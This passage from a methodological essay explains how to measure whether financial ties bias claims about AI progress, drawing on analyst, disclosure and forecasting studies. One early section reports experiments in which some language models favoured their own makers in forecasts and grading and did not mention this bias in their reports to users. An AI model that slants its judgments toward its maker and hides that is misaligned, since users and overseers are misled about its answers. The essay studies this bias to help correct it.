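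A study of financial interests in AI has a further problem, because the model that codes the claims was made by a company with a financial interest of its own. Betley and colleagues measured how much this might matter. In the first question, a user is thinking of investing in a named AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In the second, the user quotes a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, with an AI company tagged at the end, and asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI with language models by 2035. The researchers changed only the company's name, using six companies and three wordings, and collected 1,000 answers to each version. The table shows the average answer when the prompt named the model's own maker, minus the average when it named another company.

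| Model | Bubble bursts (negative favours the maker) | AGI from language models (positive favours the maker) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 points | +3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 points | Similar to Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 points | Much smaller, mostly from one wording |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | No bias | No bias |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 points | −3.9 points |

Answers to the first question may have an innocent explanation, since a model might take it to be about the named company's own prospects. That explanation is less plausible for the second question, which asks about AGI from any company. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest when answering the first question but rarely said that it had affected the number, and they mostly did not mention it when answering the second. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results,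 because they developed most of their tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find Claude's biases. They also doubt that Anthropic intended the bias, since its published principles for Claude forbid privileging the company's interests.

The design lets a researcher ask a language model the same question thousands of times and change only the company's name, which no study of people can do. The answers about other companies are a reasonable stand-in for *c₀*, the claim made with no money at stake.

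Finke and Casper found a related pattern when they tested 21 models. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more gently than other companies' controversies, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear difference. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about the maker and wholly unfavourable ones about everyone else. Finke and Casper used a Google model to choose the news stories, and this kind of dependence on a company being studied is hard to avoid.

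A bias of a few points may be as large as the effect a study is looking for. Another experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests a remedy. They gave AI agents files of answers to grade. One model had written every answer, but the labels credited four different models. On a set of mathematical problems, Anthropic's agent picked the answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model 37 per cent of the time and those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26 per cent of the time. An unbiased grader would have picked each label 25 per cent of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured its own company's label on one of two datasets. None of the agents' reports to the user mentioned the labels. In a follow-up on general questions, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both agents. A vaguer request to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Anthropic's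 agent but not for OpenAI's.

The coder should never receive the speaker's name or employer. A model may still recognise well-known quotes from its training data. To help detect this, the researcher can run a swap test, changing "Anthropic" to "OpenAI" in a sample of statements to see whether the codes change. Using models from two rival companies and comparing both with human labels, separately for insiders and outsiders, would catch much of the remaining bias.

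### Why a gap is not yet bias

Suppose that careful coding shows AI company staff expecting AGI years before outsiders do. There are at least four possible reasons.

The first is selection, meaning that the groups differed before anyone joined. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives the standard argument that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose AGI research. Experts would then be more optimistic than equally well-informed people chosen at random. In a collection of past predictions, the typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the typical other AI researcher. The gap between AI researchers and everyone else seemed to be several decades more, though those samples were small and ambiguous.

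AI Impacts, a research group, concedes that either expertise or selection could explain these gaps, and it treats the gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection effect. It also points out that sorting people into groups by optimism distorts the public record only if some groups speak more than others. Some do, with AI and AGI researchers supplying 29 of 41 predictions made since 2000.

Insiders may also know more than outsiders, and confidentiality may prevent them from giving their reasons. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that favourable research by conflicted stock analysts at investment banks conveyed inside information that the threat of legal liability made too costly to state openly. On that view, a conflicted speaker's enthusiasm is sometimes more informative than an outsider's.

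Even without a financial incentive, new employees may also absorb the assumptions their colleagues share, as they would in a monastery or a physics department.

The remaining reason is incentive, which can change what people say or what they believe. An employee may privately expect AGI in 2033 and say 2031 to please investors, or may come to believe 2031 because that belief is comfortable and profitable. Selection, information and colleagues all affect *c₀*. Only incentive makes *c* differ from *c₀*, so only its effect counts as bias from a financial interest.

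### Splitting an eleven-year gap

In a hypothetical study, a researcher asks outsiders when they expect AGI, and asks the same question of people who have accepted jobs at AI companies but not yet started. Two years later, the researcher surveys those recruits again with an anonymous questionnaire, then collects their public statements. The outsiders are also asked again, and their answer has not changed.

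| Who, and in what setting | Median forecast | Years earlier than the row above | What could explain the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 2042 | | |
| Recruits just before joining | 2035 | 7 | Selection, or expertise the recruits already had |
| The same people two years later, anonymously | 2033 | 2 | Inside information, colleagues' opinion, or incentive acting on belief |
| The same people, in public | 2031 | 2 | Incentive acting on speech |

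The 11-year gap between the first and last rows should not all be attributed to money. Seven of those years existed before the recruits had earned a salary. The next two could have several causes, which this design cannot separate. Only the last two suggest fairly directly that an incentive affected what people said, since the same people with the same knowledge gave a different answer when others could hear it. Even that difference might come from loyalty or a wish to sound decisive instead of money.

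If the middle step came entirely from employees' beliefs shifting towards their interests, incentive would account for four years. It could account for more if some recruits had adjusted their views while hoping for the job. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, raised this problem for stock analysts, who may feel pressure to please a company that might become their bank's client. A doctoral student who wants to work at an AI company is in a similar position, so the answer "before joining" may already reflect some incentive.

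Asking the outsiders twice is essential. Had their median moved from 2042 to 2041, perhaps because a new model impressed everybody, one of the recruits' two years would be general news and only one would be due to joining:

(2035 − 2033) − (2042 − 2041) = 1

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the jobs, the recruits would have changed their minds as much as the outsiders did.

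### What stock analysts can teach

Financial economists have worked on the same puzzle with better data, because share prices and company earnings provide an outcome within about a year. An investment bank earns fees by underwriting a company's initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, and also employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 American IPOs from 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations in the first year, 112 from analysts at the lead underwriter and 102 from analysts elsewhere.

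In the 30 trading days before a recommendation, shares recommended by their own underwriter had fallen by an average of 1.6 per cent relative to companies of similar size, while those recommended by other analysts had risen by 4.1 per cent. Underwriters seemed to recommend a client's shares when the price needed support. Over the following year, again relative to companies of similar size, the underwriters' picks lost 5.3 per cent and the other analysts' picks gained 13.1 per cent. Adjusting for company size, industry and timing reduced the difference from 18.4 to 15.5 percentage points.

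That result counts against the idea that underwriters just know more, because their access to the company's books should have made their recommendations better. Share prices also rose less immediately after underwriters' recommendations than after other analysts' (2.7 per cent against 4.4 per cent), though chance could explain that difference. Michaely and Womack also report a gap in returns of more than 50 percentage points over two years, which deserves less weight. They grouped companies by who had recommended them during the first year but counted returns from the offering itself, so some of the gap had opened before the recommendations appeared.

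Their most useful test compares the shares each bank recommended after underwriting them with the shares it recommended but had not underwritten. For 12 of 14 banks, the shares the bank had not underwritten did better. If underwriting made no difference, at least 12 of the 14 banks would show this pattern less than 1 per cent of the time. Because the comparison is within each bank, differences in skill between banks cannot explain the result. To apply the test to AI, researchers could ask a company's employees to forecast the performance of their own models and of rivals' models, then compare the errors.

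Selection could still explain the result of this test. If companies choose the banks that think most highly of them, a bank's analysts would be sincerely too optimistic about its clients but not about other companies. Analysts may also grow attached to a company they helped to launch. Michaely and Womack admit that their data cannot decisively separate these explanations from a deliberate favour to a client. They therefore asked finance professionals to choose between sincere over-optimism and strategic behaviour. All 13 investment managers who replied chose strategic behaviour, as did 10 of 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are mildly persuasive because they reflect badly on the bankers, but a poll of 26 people shows only what finance professionals believe about their own industry.

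Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, studied mergers of brokerage firms because these caused changes that no analyst had chosen. When two firms that cover the same company merge, one of the two analysts usually loses the job or moves. Hong and Kacperczyk found 15 such mergers between 1984 and 2005, affecting 948 stocks. They measured how forecasts of company earnings changed from the year before each merger to the year after, and subtracted the change for similar stocks that the merger had not affected. They measured bias as forecast earnings per share minus actual earnings per share, as a percentage of the previous year's share price. For a typical stock, the bias was about 2.7 per cent, on the optimistic side.

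The affected stocks lost about one analyst each, and average bias rose by 0.13 percentage points. That is small compared with 2.7, and the statistical evidence for the average rise alone is borderline. But the rise was nearly as large, and the evidence for it stronger, among analysts who worked for neither merging firm, so it did not come from the merged firms keeping their more optimistic analysts. Bias rose most where competition had been weakest, by 0.78 points for stocks that started with five or fewer analysts, and barely changed for stocks with more than 20. Ordinary regressions comparing heavily and lightly covered stocks had found an effect of 0.02 points at most. Hong and Kacperczyk attribute the difference to selection, because analysts tend to cover stocks they already like.

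Their experiment measures the effect of losing a competitor, not of acquiring a conflict of interest, since the remaining analysts had much the same conflicts before and after. It does show that optimism responds to the presence of rivals who might contradict it, which would be difficult to explain if all optimism were sincere and fixed. However, *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?* proposes that mergers also change how hard analysts work and how closely they follow one another. If so, a forecast could change for reasons unrelated to pleasing the companies.

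### Choosing a design

| Design | What it removes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same person before and after gaining a tie | Differences between people that existed beforehand | Information and colleagues change too; incentives may begin early; people who leave drop out of the data |
| Anonymous against public answers from the same people | Selection, information and sincere belief | People may not trust the anonymity, or may repeat themselves to seem consistent; it misses beliefs that have already bent |
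| Matched claims, such as one forecaster on an employer's and a rival's models | General optimism and differences in skill | The forecaster may know more about the employer, or have joined it out of admiration |
| Natural experiment, in which an outside event changes a stake or the competition | The speaker's own choice | The event may change something else at the same time; suitable events are rare |

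The study has to keep following people after they leave their employer, because losing them can seriously distort the results. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic after four months with a warning about extinction, would be missing from any follow-up limited to people who stayed two years. If worried employees resign and optimistic ones stay, the workforce becomes more optimistic on average without anybody changing their mind.

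Numbers also affect the choice. Suppose that forecasts of AGI have a standard deviation of 10 years between people, and the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-year difference at the 5 per cent threshold. Assigning some people to answer anonymously and others publicly requires

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2² ≈ 392 people in each group

If everyone answers both ways, and the difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of four years, the number falls to

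(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 2² ≈ 32 people in all

A laboratory could plausibly supply 32 volunteers but not 784. In the smaller study, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, so researchers should ask the two questions weeks apart and in random order. Real forecasts are also badly skewed, and some people answer "never", so comparing medians or the share who expect AGI before a given year is safer than comparing averages. Either comparison needs a larger sample than these formulas suggest.

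Acquisitions may offer the best natural experiment in AI. When a large AI company buys a small one, the small company's staff may receive shares in a business they never applied to join. Comparing their forecasts before and after the deal with those of staff at similar companies that were not acquired would largely avoid the selection that AI Impacts describes. However, the acquired staff would also gain new colleagues and access to new models on the same day as the shares, and these could change their forecasts too. Comparing employees who received large grants with those who received small ones would help isolate the effect of the shares, provided that the company had not given the most shares to its keenest believers.

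## Finding out who has a financial interest

All of these designs depend on knowing who has a stake. In medicine, payment records can show this. Time's *Cancer doctors on social media are often paid by drug companies* describes a study of 634 cancer doctors active on Twitter. The researchers looked up what drug companies had paid each doctor in 2014, excluding research grants, and found that 72 per cent had received something and 44 per cent more than $1,000. They did not analyse the tweets, so the payments may have had no effect on what the doctors wrote, but the records showed whose tweets could be compared.

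Nobody keeps such a register for AI. A researcher has to assemble one from records that people keep for other reasons.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliations printed on a paper | Current employer | Second jobs the author left off, past jobs, shares |
| Funding statements | Grants for that paper | Earlier grants, and help the author did not think of as funding |
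| OpenAlex, a free index of papers and their authors | Past employers, funders and co-authors | Ties that produced no paper; it can also confuse people who share a name |
| Companies' lists of award winners | Fellowships and open grants | Private gifts and contracts |
| CVs and personal websites | Consulting, jobs and grants, often by year | Whatever the person leaves out |
| Securities filings | Holdings of directors, senior executives and large shareholders | Most employees, and nearly all holdings in private companies |
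| Philanthropic grant databases | Who pays for research groups and evaluators | The donor's own investments |

Gaps in disclosure can be large. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, counted more than 1,000 people named on Meta's research blog as winners of its awards or fellowships, but found only 472 papers in OpenAlex by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. These numbers do not give a rate of non-disclosure, because one winner may write ten papers and another none, but 472 papers is few for so many recipients. Some authors named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not accuse them of hiding anything, and guess that researchers often consider such ties irrelevant to their work.

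Publication records are especially weak for AI start-ups. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports on John Ioannidis's study of 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion. More than half had never published a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, only eight had five or more such papers. Someone who works at one of these companies for two years and then joins a think tank may not appear in OpenAlex.

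It helps to record each tie separately, with the person, the company, the kind of tie, the start and end dates, the amount if known, and the document that proves it. The researcher can then apply a narrow or a broad definition to the same data. Whoever searches for ties should not know how the coders rated each person's claims, and should search equally hard for everyone. Otherwise a searcher who distrusts the most enthusiastic people will search their CVs more thoroughly, find more ties, and create a correlation between ties and hype.

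### Choices that change the answer

Whether an AI evaluator, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, counts as independent depends on how financial ties are defined, as a recent argument shows. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls on AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". The forum, a group of twelve research organisations, also publishes a checklist for independent evaluations called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists financial interests that this checklist would miss.

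The checklist's employment question covers only evaluators who work for the company "simultaneously", so it misses a job that ended last month or one that starts next month. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, assessed Anthropic in November 2026 with a team that included someone in talks about a job there. In its disclosures, METR accurately answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to the system card for GPT-4o later co-wrote a different group's evaluation of the same model. Journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the 48 months before they submit a paper.

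Former employees who hold shares have a financial interest until they sell them, so even a four-year cutoff is too short. Jacob Coxon, for example, still owned OpenAI equity when he resigned from Anthropic. The record therefore needs separate dates for employment and for holdings. Most people do not publish their holdings, so a study may have to classify former employees of private AI companies as "equity unknown".

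The researcher also has to decide which companies to include when recording financial ties. A stake in a rival can matter as much as a stake in the company under discussion, but it creates the opposite incentive. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a link to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and a panel member with such a link may discuss the recommendations it affects but not vote on them. In AI, Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A study that records only "tied to an AI company" would group Goodfire with an evaluator funded by OpenAI, although the two have opposing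 interests in a report on OpenAI.

Free computing, early access to models and access to company data are worth money, but authors may not list them as funding. Paying for a test also creates a financial tie, as when OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark. I would record each kind separately, because we can't tell from the medical evidence whether a grant, a salary and free supplies have the same effect.

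Finally, whoever classifies the papers has to decide whether one author's job is enough to count the whole paper as tied. If one researcher in ten has a tie and they are spread randomly across papers, 41 per cent of papers with five authors will include at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵), as will 65 per cent of papers with ten. Under that rule, the share of tied papers can rise over the years just because teams grow.

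A study should name its main definition in the preregistered plan and report the results under a narrower and a broader one as well.

### A worked model from social media research

In January 2026, members of the team that had counted Meta's award winners published a much fuller study. It covers research on social media, not AI, though some of the companies, such as Meta and Google, develop both. The team examined 295 papers from top journals for disclosable ties, meaning funding, employment or collaboration that a journal's rules would require an author to declare. They searched public data for each author's history and checked every tie by hand.

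Only 20 per cent of the 295 papers showed any link to industry, but 49 per cent had a disclosable tie. Even among papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie. Someone who relied on the papers alone would have wrongly classed more than 80 of them as independent.

Editors and reviewers had undisclosed industry ties too. Counting these along with the authors' ties, the team estimated that only about one paper in five was independent of industry from writing to acceptance. A study of AI claims could also record the financial ties of the people who choose conference papers, edit reports or commission articles.

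The team checked the public data against editors' CVs and found that it had caught only 14 per cent of the years in which an editor had industry funding. It could have caught a larger share of the funded editors, because one funded year is enough to identify an editor. If each year had an independent 14 per cent chance of being found, the data would catch 53 per cent of editors with five funded years (1 − 0.86⁵). The share is probably lower, because years under the same grant tend to be found or missed together. The search also could not find unrestricted gifts, shares, board seats, consulting, or jobs that produced no publications. The true share of tied papers is therefore probably above 49 per cent.

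Papers with industry ties received more attention from other researchers, policymakers, the news media and social media users. They were also less likely to study the effects of a platform's own design. The collection contained nearly twice as many papers on how users share misinformation as on how platforms work, although the papers on sharing drew half as many citations each. This pattern would benefit a company that wants its users blamed, but the team could not tell whether ties had changed what scientists studied or companies had supported scientists who already studied convenient topics. The team also could not tell whether ties made scientists more prominent or prominent scientists were more likely to form ties.

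Most of the ties belonged to a small group of scientists with long-standing relationships with the companies, so here too the person is a better unit of analysis than the paper. The team measured bias only in the broad choice of topic, so their work does not show whether papers with ties to the companies reached more favorable conclusions about them.

Outsiders can't recheck the labels, because the team withheld the data to avoid identifying individuals. The team published unusually detailed declarations of their own interests, including one member's role on a $50,000 Meta grant and Microsoft's support for a centre two of them belong to. They suggest that independent authors state that they have had no funding from, collaboration with or employment by any company in the field.

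### What researchers have counted in AI

No published study has applied the whole method to AI, but two large ones each cover part of it. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined authors' affiliations in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. They downloaded the papers from the field's main archive and used a list of name patterns to sort the affiliations. "GmbH", "Ltd" or "OpenAI" marked a company, and "University" marked a non-company. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 more than one in three did. Only 2.68 per cent of all the papers had company authors alone.

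The method takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it counts an affiliation with Uber the same as one with OpenAI and ignores grants, shares and past jobs. To remove badly converted files, Bosten and Kleinberg dropped 663 papers with more than 100 references or authors. This may also have removed long reviews, where medical researchers found some of the strongest sponsorship effects. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, so there were no declarations to compare with the affiliations.

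In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used papers' acknowledgements to identify their funders. They used the commercial database Scopus to gather 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They then collected the names of 78,333 funders from those papers and others linked to them by citations. One person looked up the funders that appeared most often, about 5 per cent of the names but 74 per cent of all mentions, and identified 216 companies. Software then compared the remaining names with those companies. Companies had funded 4,801 of the conference papers, or about 10 per cent. The share rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

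This count is also a minimum. It leaves out free computing, anything the authors forgot to acknowledge, and any funder the person checking could not identify. Company staff writing on company time may have no grant to acknowledge, so some of the 19,820 "non-funded" papers may come from the industry. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, is absent because Scopus did not cover it. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted there in 2023.

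Both studies cover two conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on 32 and 35 per cent of papers respectively, while Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding for about 11 per cent of papers at the two conferences combined. Their periods differ, but most of the threefold gap probably comes from how each study defined a company tie. An earlier study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which Gnewuch and Ruas cite, defined ties more broadly and covered a narrower topic.

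| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 AI conference papers | A company among the funders in the acknowledgements | About 10% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 NLP papers | An author with a company affiliation | 27.65% |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | AI papers on ethics and society | An author with financial ties to a large technology company | 59% |

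None of these studies tested whether the ties change what papers conclude. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. They report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and take it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent. Companies also publish software and datasets that other researchers have to cite, so their papers may be cited more often without having more influence on anyone's opinions.

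### Five unlisted affiliations

A search of printed affiliations can miss ties that are easy to find elsewhere. The 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy listed its authors' universities but, as Casper and colleagues pointed out, omitted five authors' company affiliations. One of the five was a Meta vice president, and the others were co-founders of companies including World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, any of which new AI laws might affect. A program that read only the printed affiliations would have classified the article as free of industry ties, an error that checking the five authors' CVs would have corrected.

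The closest thing to a reply seems to be a note added to the article in October 2024, acknowledging that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and saying that the article gave their personal views. The note did not name the authors or the companies, so Casper and colleagues still consider the conflicts undisclosed. They argue that a policymaker who knew these names might read the article quite differently.

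That seems right as a complaint about disclosure, but it is weak evidence of bias, since the other twelve authors signed the same text. All five are also among the twenty authors of a later version, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, which requires authors to declare competing interests. A researcher could compare the recommendations in the two versions, but any differences could also be due to changes in the authors and the political situation.

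### Ties through philanthropy

Some financial interests reach a speaker through a charity. For example, an investor who owns shares in an AI company may also fund a foundation that gives grants to people who study AI risk, test models or forecast progress. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces such chains through several members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The post also describes the Forecasting Research Institute as funded by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and treats AI as a major danger.

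The largest funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of its money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, which is not a strong source, puts his stake at 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of the company and says he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

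People can also have family and career ties to AI companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He later took a job at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. A record of only his own jobs would miss the tie he had to Anthropic through her from the company's founding until it hired him. The same article reports that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, had invested $500 million in Anthropic while he backed efforts to reduce the danger from AI.

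More of this money is coming. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes organisations preparing for large donations from the company's staff. Semafor quotes an estimate that planned share listings, mainly those of Anthropic and OpenAI, could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If so, many people who study AI companies will depend on money made from those companies.

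Critics already treat these links as disqualifying. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, and *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) raises a similar complaint about a United Nations panel. The evaluators' letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Those conditions cover direct ties but don't specifically address a donor's shares.

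Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, but argues that the structure still damages public trust. Measuring bias is separate from measuring trust. A donor who puts shares in a charity no longer profits from them personally, but the charity will have more to give away if the shares rise, so its grantees may still gain.

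A rough calculation can estimate an evaluator's indirect interest in an AI company. Suppose the evaluator receives 60 per cent of its income from one foundation, and shares in the company make up 20 per cent of the foundation's assets. If the foundation spends in proportion to its assets, then 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of the evaluator's income moves with the company's share price. This is a real interest, but much weaker than that of an employee with half their savings in the same shares. The calculation ignores the evaluator's fear of losing the grant altogether, which could matter more.

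The direction of bias is also harder to predict than with a salary, because a donor's concern about safety and financial interest in their shares can favor opposite conclusions. One testable prediction is that grantees of a donor with Anthropic shares will judge Anthropic more gently relative to OpenAI than evaluators without such a donor do. A chart of connections can show which evaluators to compare, but not whether their judgments differ in this way.

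### How missed ties hide bias

Missed ties make an industry's influence look small. They also put tied papers into the comparison group, which makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose that 50 of 100 papers have industry ties but the researcher has found only 20 of them. Tied papers reach favourable conclusions 60 per cent of the time and untied papers 40 per cent, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. If the 20 identified papers are typical of tied papers, the researcher will measure a gap of only 12.5 points, because 47.5 per cent of the comparison group will have favourable conclusions.

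| Group | Papers | Favourable | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as tied | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Tied, but not labelled | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| No tie | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All papers without a label | 80 | 38 | 47.5% |

The researcher compares 60 per cent with 47.5 per cent and reports a gap of 12.5 points. Because the gap is smaller and the groups are now unequal, the study would also need about four times as many papers to have the same chance of detecting it.

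If *h* is the share of the supposedly independent group that has hidden ties, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *h*)

Here *h* is 30/80, or 0.375, and 20 × 0.625 = 12.5. In the social media study, 42 per cent of the papers whose authors declared no interests had a tie. If the same were true of AI papers, a study that accepted such declarations without checking them would detect only 58 per cent of the true gap.

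Counting too many links as financial interests also shrinks the measured gap. Suppose the researcher counts every distant philanthropic link, and so labels all 50 tied papers plus 25 papers whose links have no influence on them. Of the 75 labelled papers, 40 (53.3 per cent) are favourable, compared with 40 per cent of the remaining 25. The measured gap is 13.3 points, barely larger than when 30 ties were missing.

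Researchers can also use the formula to correct the measured gap. They can estimate *h* by thoroughly checking the CVs of a random sample of authors from the unlabelled group. If 37.5 per cent of the sample have ties, dividing the measured gap of 12.5 points by 0.625 (1 − *h*) gives the true gap of 20 points.

This works only if the labelled papers resemble the tied papers that the search missed, and they may not. Perhaps people who disclose their ties are more careful in general. If 10 of the 20 labelled papers and 20 of the 30 hidden ones are favourable, the overall rate for tied papers is still 60 per cent. But the rate is 50 per cent for the labelled papers and also for the 80 unlabelled ones (40 of 80), so the measured gap is zero, and dividing it by any number still gives zero. If the easiest ties to find are the strongest, such as employment, the measured gap is too large. With 16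 favourable papers among the 20 labelled and 14 among the 30 hidden, the researcher would compare 80 per cent with 42.5 per cent and report a gap of 37.5 points, nearly double the true one. The CV sample should therefore be large enough to compare the claims of people with hidden ties with those of people whose ties were already known.

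## Testing forecasts of AI progress

Once a researcher knows who has a stake, forecasts are the easiest claims to test because they can later be checked against what happened. The researcher asks people with and without a financial interest the same question, with the same date and the same rules for settling it, and compares their answers. After that date, the researcher checks both groups' answers against the outcome.

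### Scoring a forecast

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. In late 2025, a panel of experts predicted how well the best AI model would do in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The signed error is 14 − 33 = −19 percentage points, and the gap cannot shrink, because the question asks for the best score of the year.

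A forecaster who expects too little progress has a negative error on test scores but a positive error on dates. For example, someone who predicts 2035 for an event that happens in 2030 has an error of +5 years. A study that combines scores and dates has to reverse the sign of one of them first.

Forecasts given as probabilities need a different measure. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets this as a probability of about 65 per cent for the six-month deadline. AI was not writing 90 per cent of code by then, so the forecast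 scores 0.65² ≈ 0.42. A sceptic who had said 20 per cent would score 0.04.

The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by saying what they believe. If an employee believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The employee can change only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* = *q*. An employee who believes the probability is 40 per cent but reports 70 per cent adds 0.09 to the expected penalty. Prizes based on the score therefore reward honesty, although a small prize may not outweigh the effect on the employee's shares if investors hear the forecast.

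Outcomes cannot reveal bias on their own. If the interested group forecasts *f₁*, the disinterested group forecasts *f₂* and the truth is *x*, the difference between their signed errors is

(*f₁* − *x*) − (*f₂* − *x*) = *f₁* − *f₂*

The outcome helps to explain the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts because it shows which group was closer, though it doesn't change the size of the gap. Insiders' errors should be smaller if their forecasts differ because they know more, but there is no reason to expect this if the difference comes from their financial interests.

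### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest set of comparable forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, answered the same questions, as did about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy.

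The four expert groups gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more or less AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent, showed a statistically significant difference. Murphy and colleagues consider this close to what chance would produce, and say it casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are unusually optimistic.

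Chance alone would produce about 20 differences at the 5 per cent threshold. The 408 comparisons are far from independent, because the 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, each asked for several dates or percentiles. A few unusually optimistic people could therefore produce several differences at once. If the comparisons were independent, 32 differences would be surprisingly many, about 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number. Half of the comparisons do not involve the industry group. The count is compatible with no difference between the groups or with a small one.

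"Industry" is also a broad label. Only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other large or well-funded AI companies or had contributed to leading models. If the 20 gave answers 10 points higher than everyone else, and the other 56 answered like the non-industry panelists, the industry average would be only 2.6 points higher. The published figures group people by employer rather than shareholding, so they don't show whether engineers with a lot of equity answered differently from those with none.

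Comparing just those 20 with the 263 experts outside industry would avoid the dilution, but 20 is a small number. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 per cent threshold, the difference has to be about

2.8 × √(1/20 + 1/263) ≈ 0.65 standard deviations

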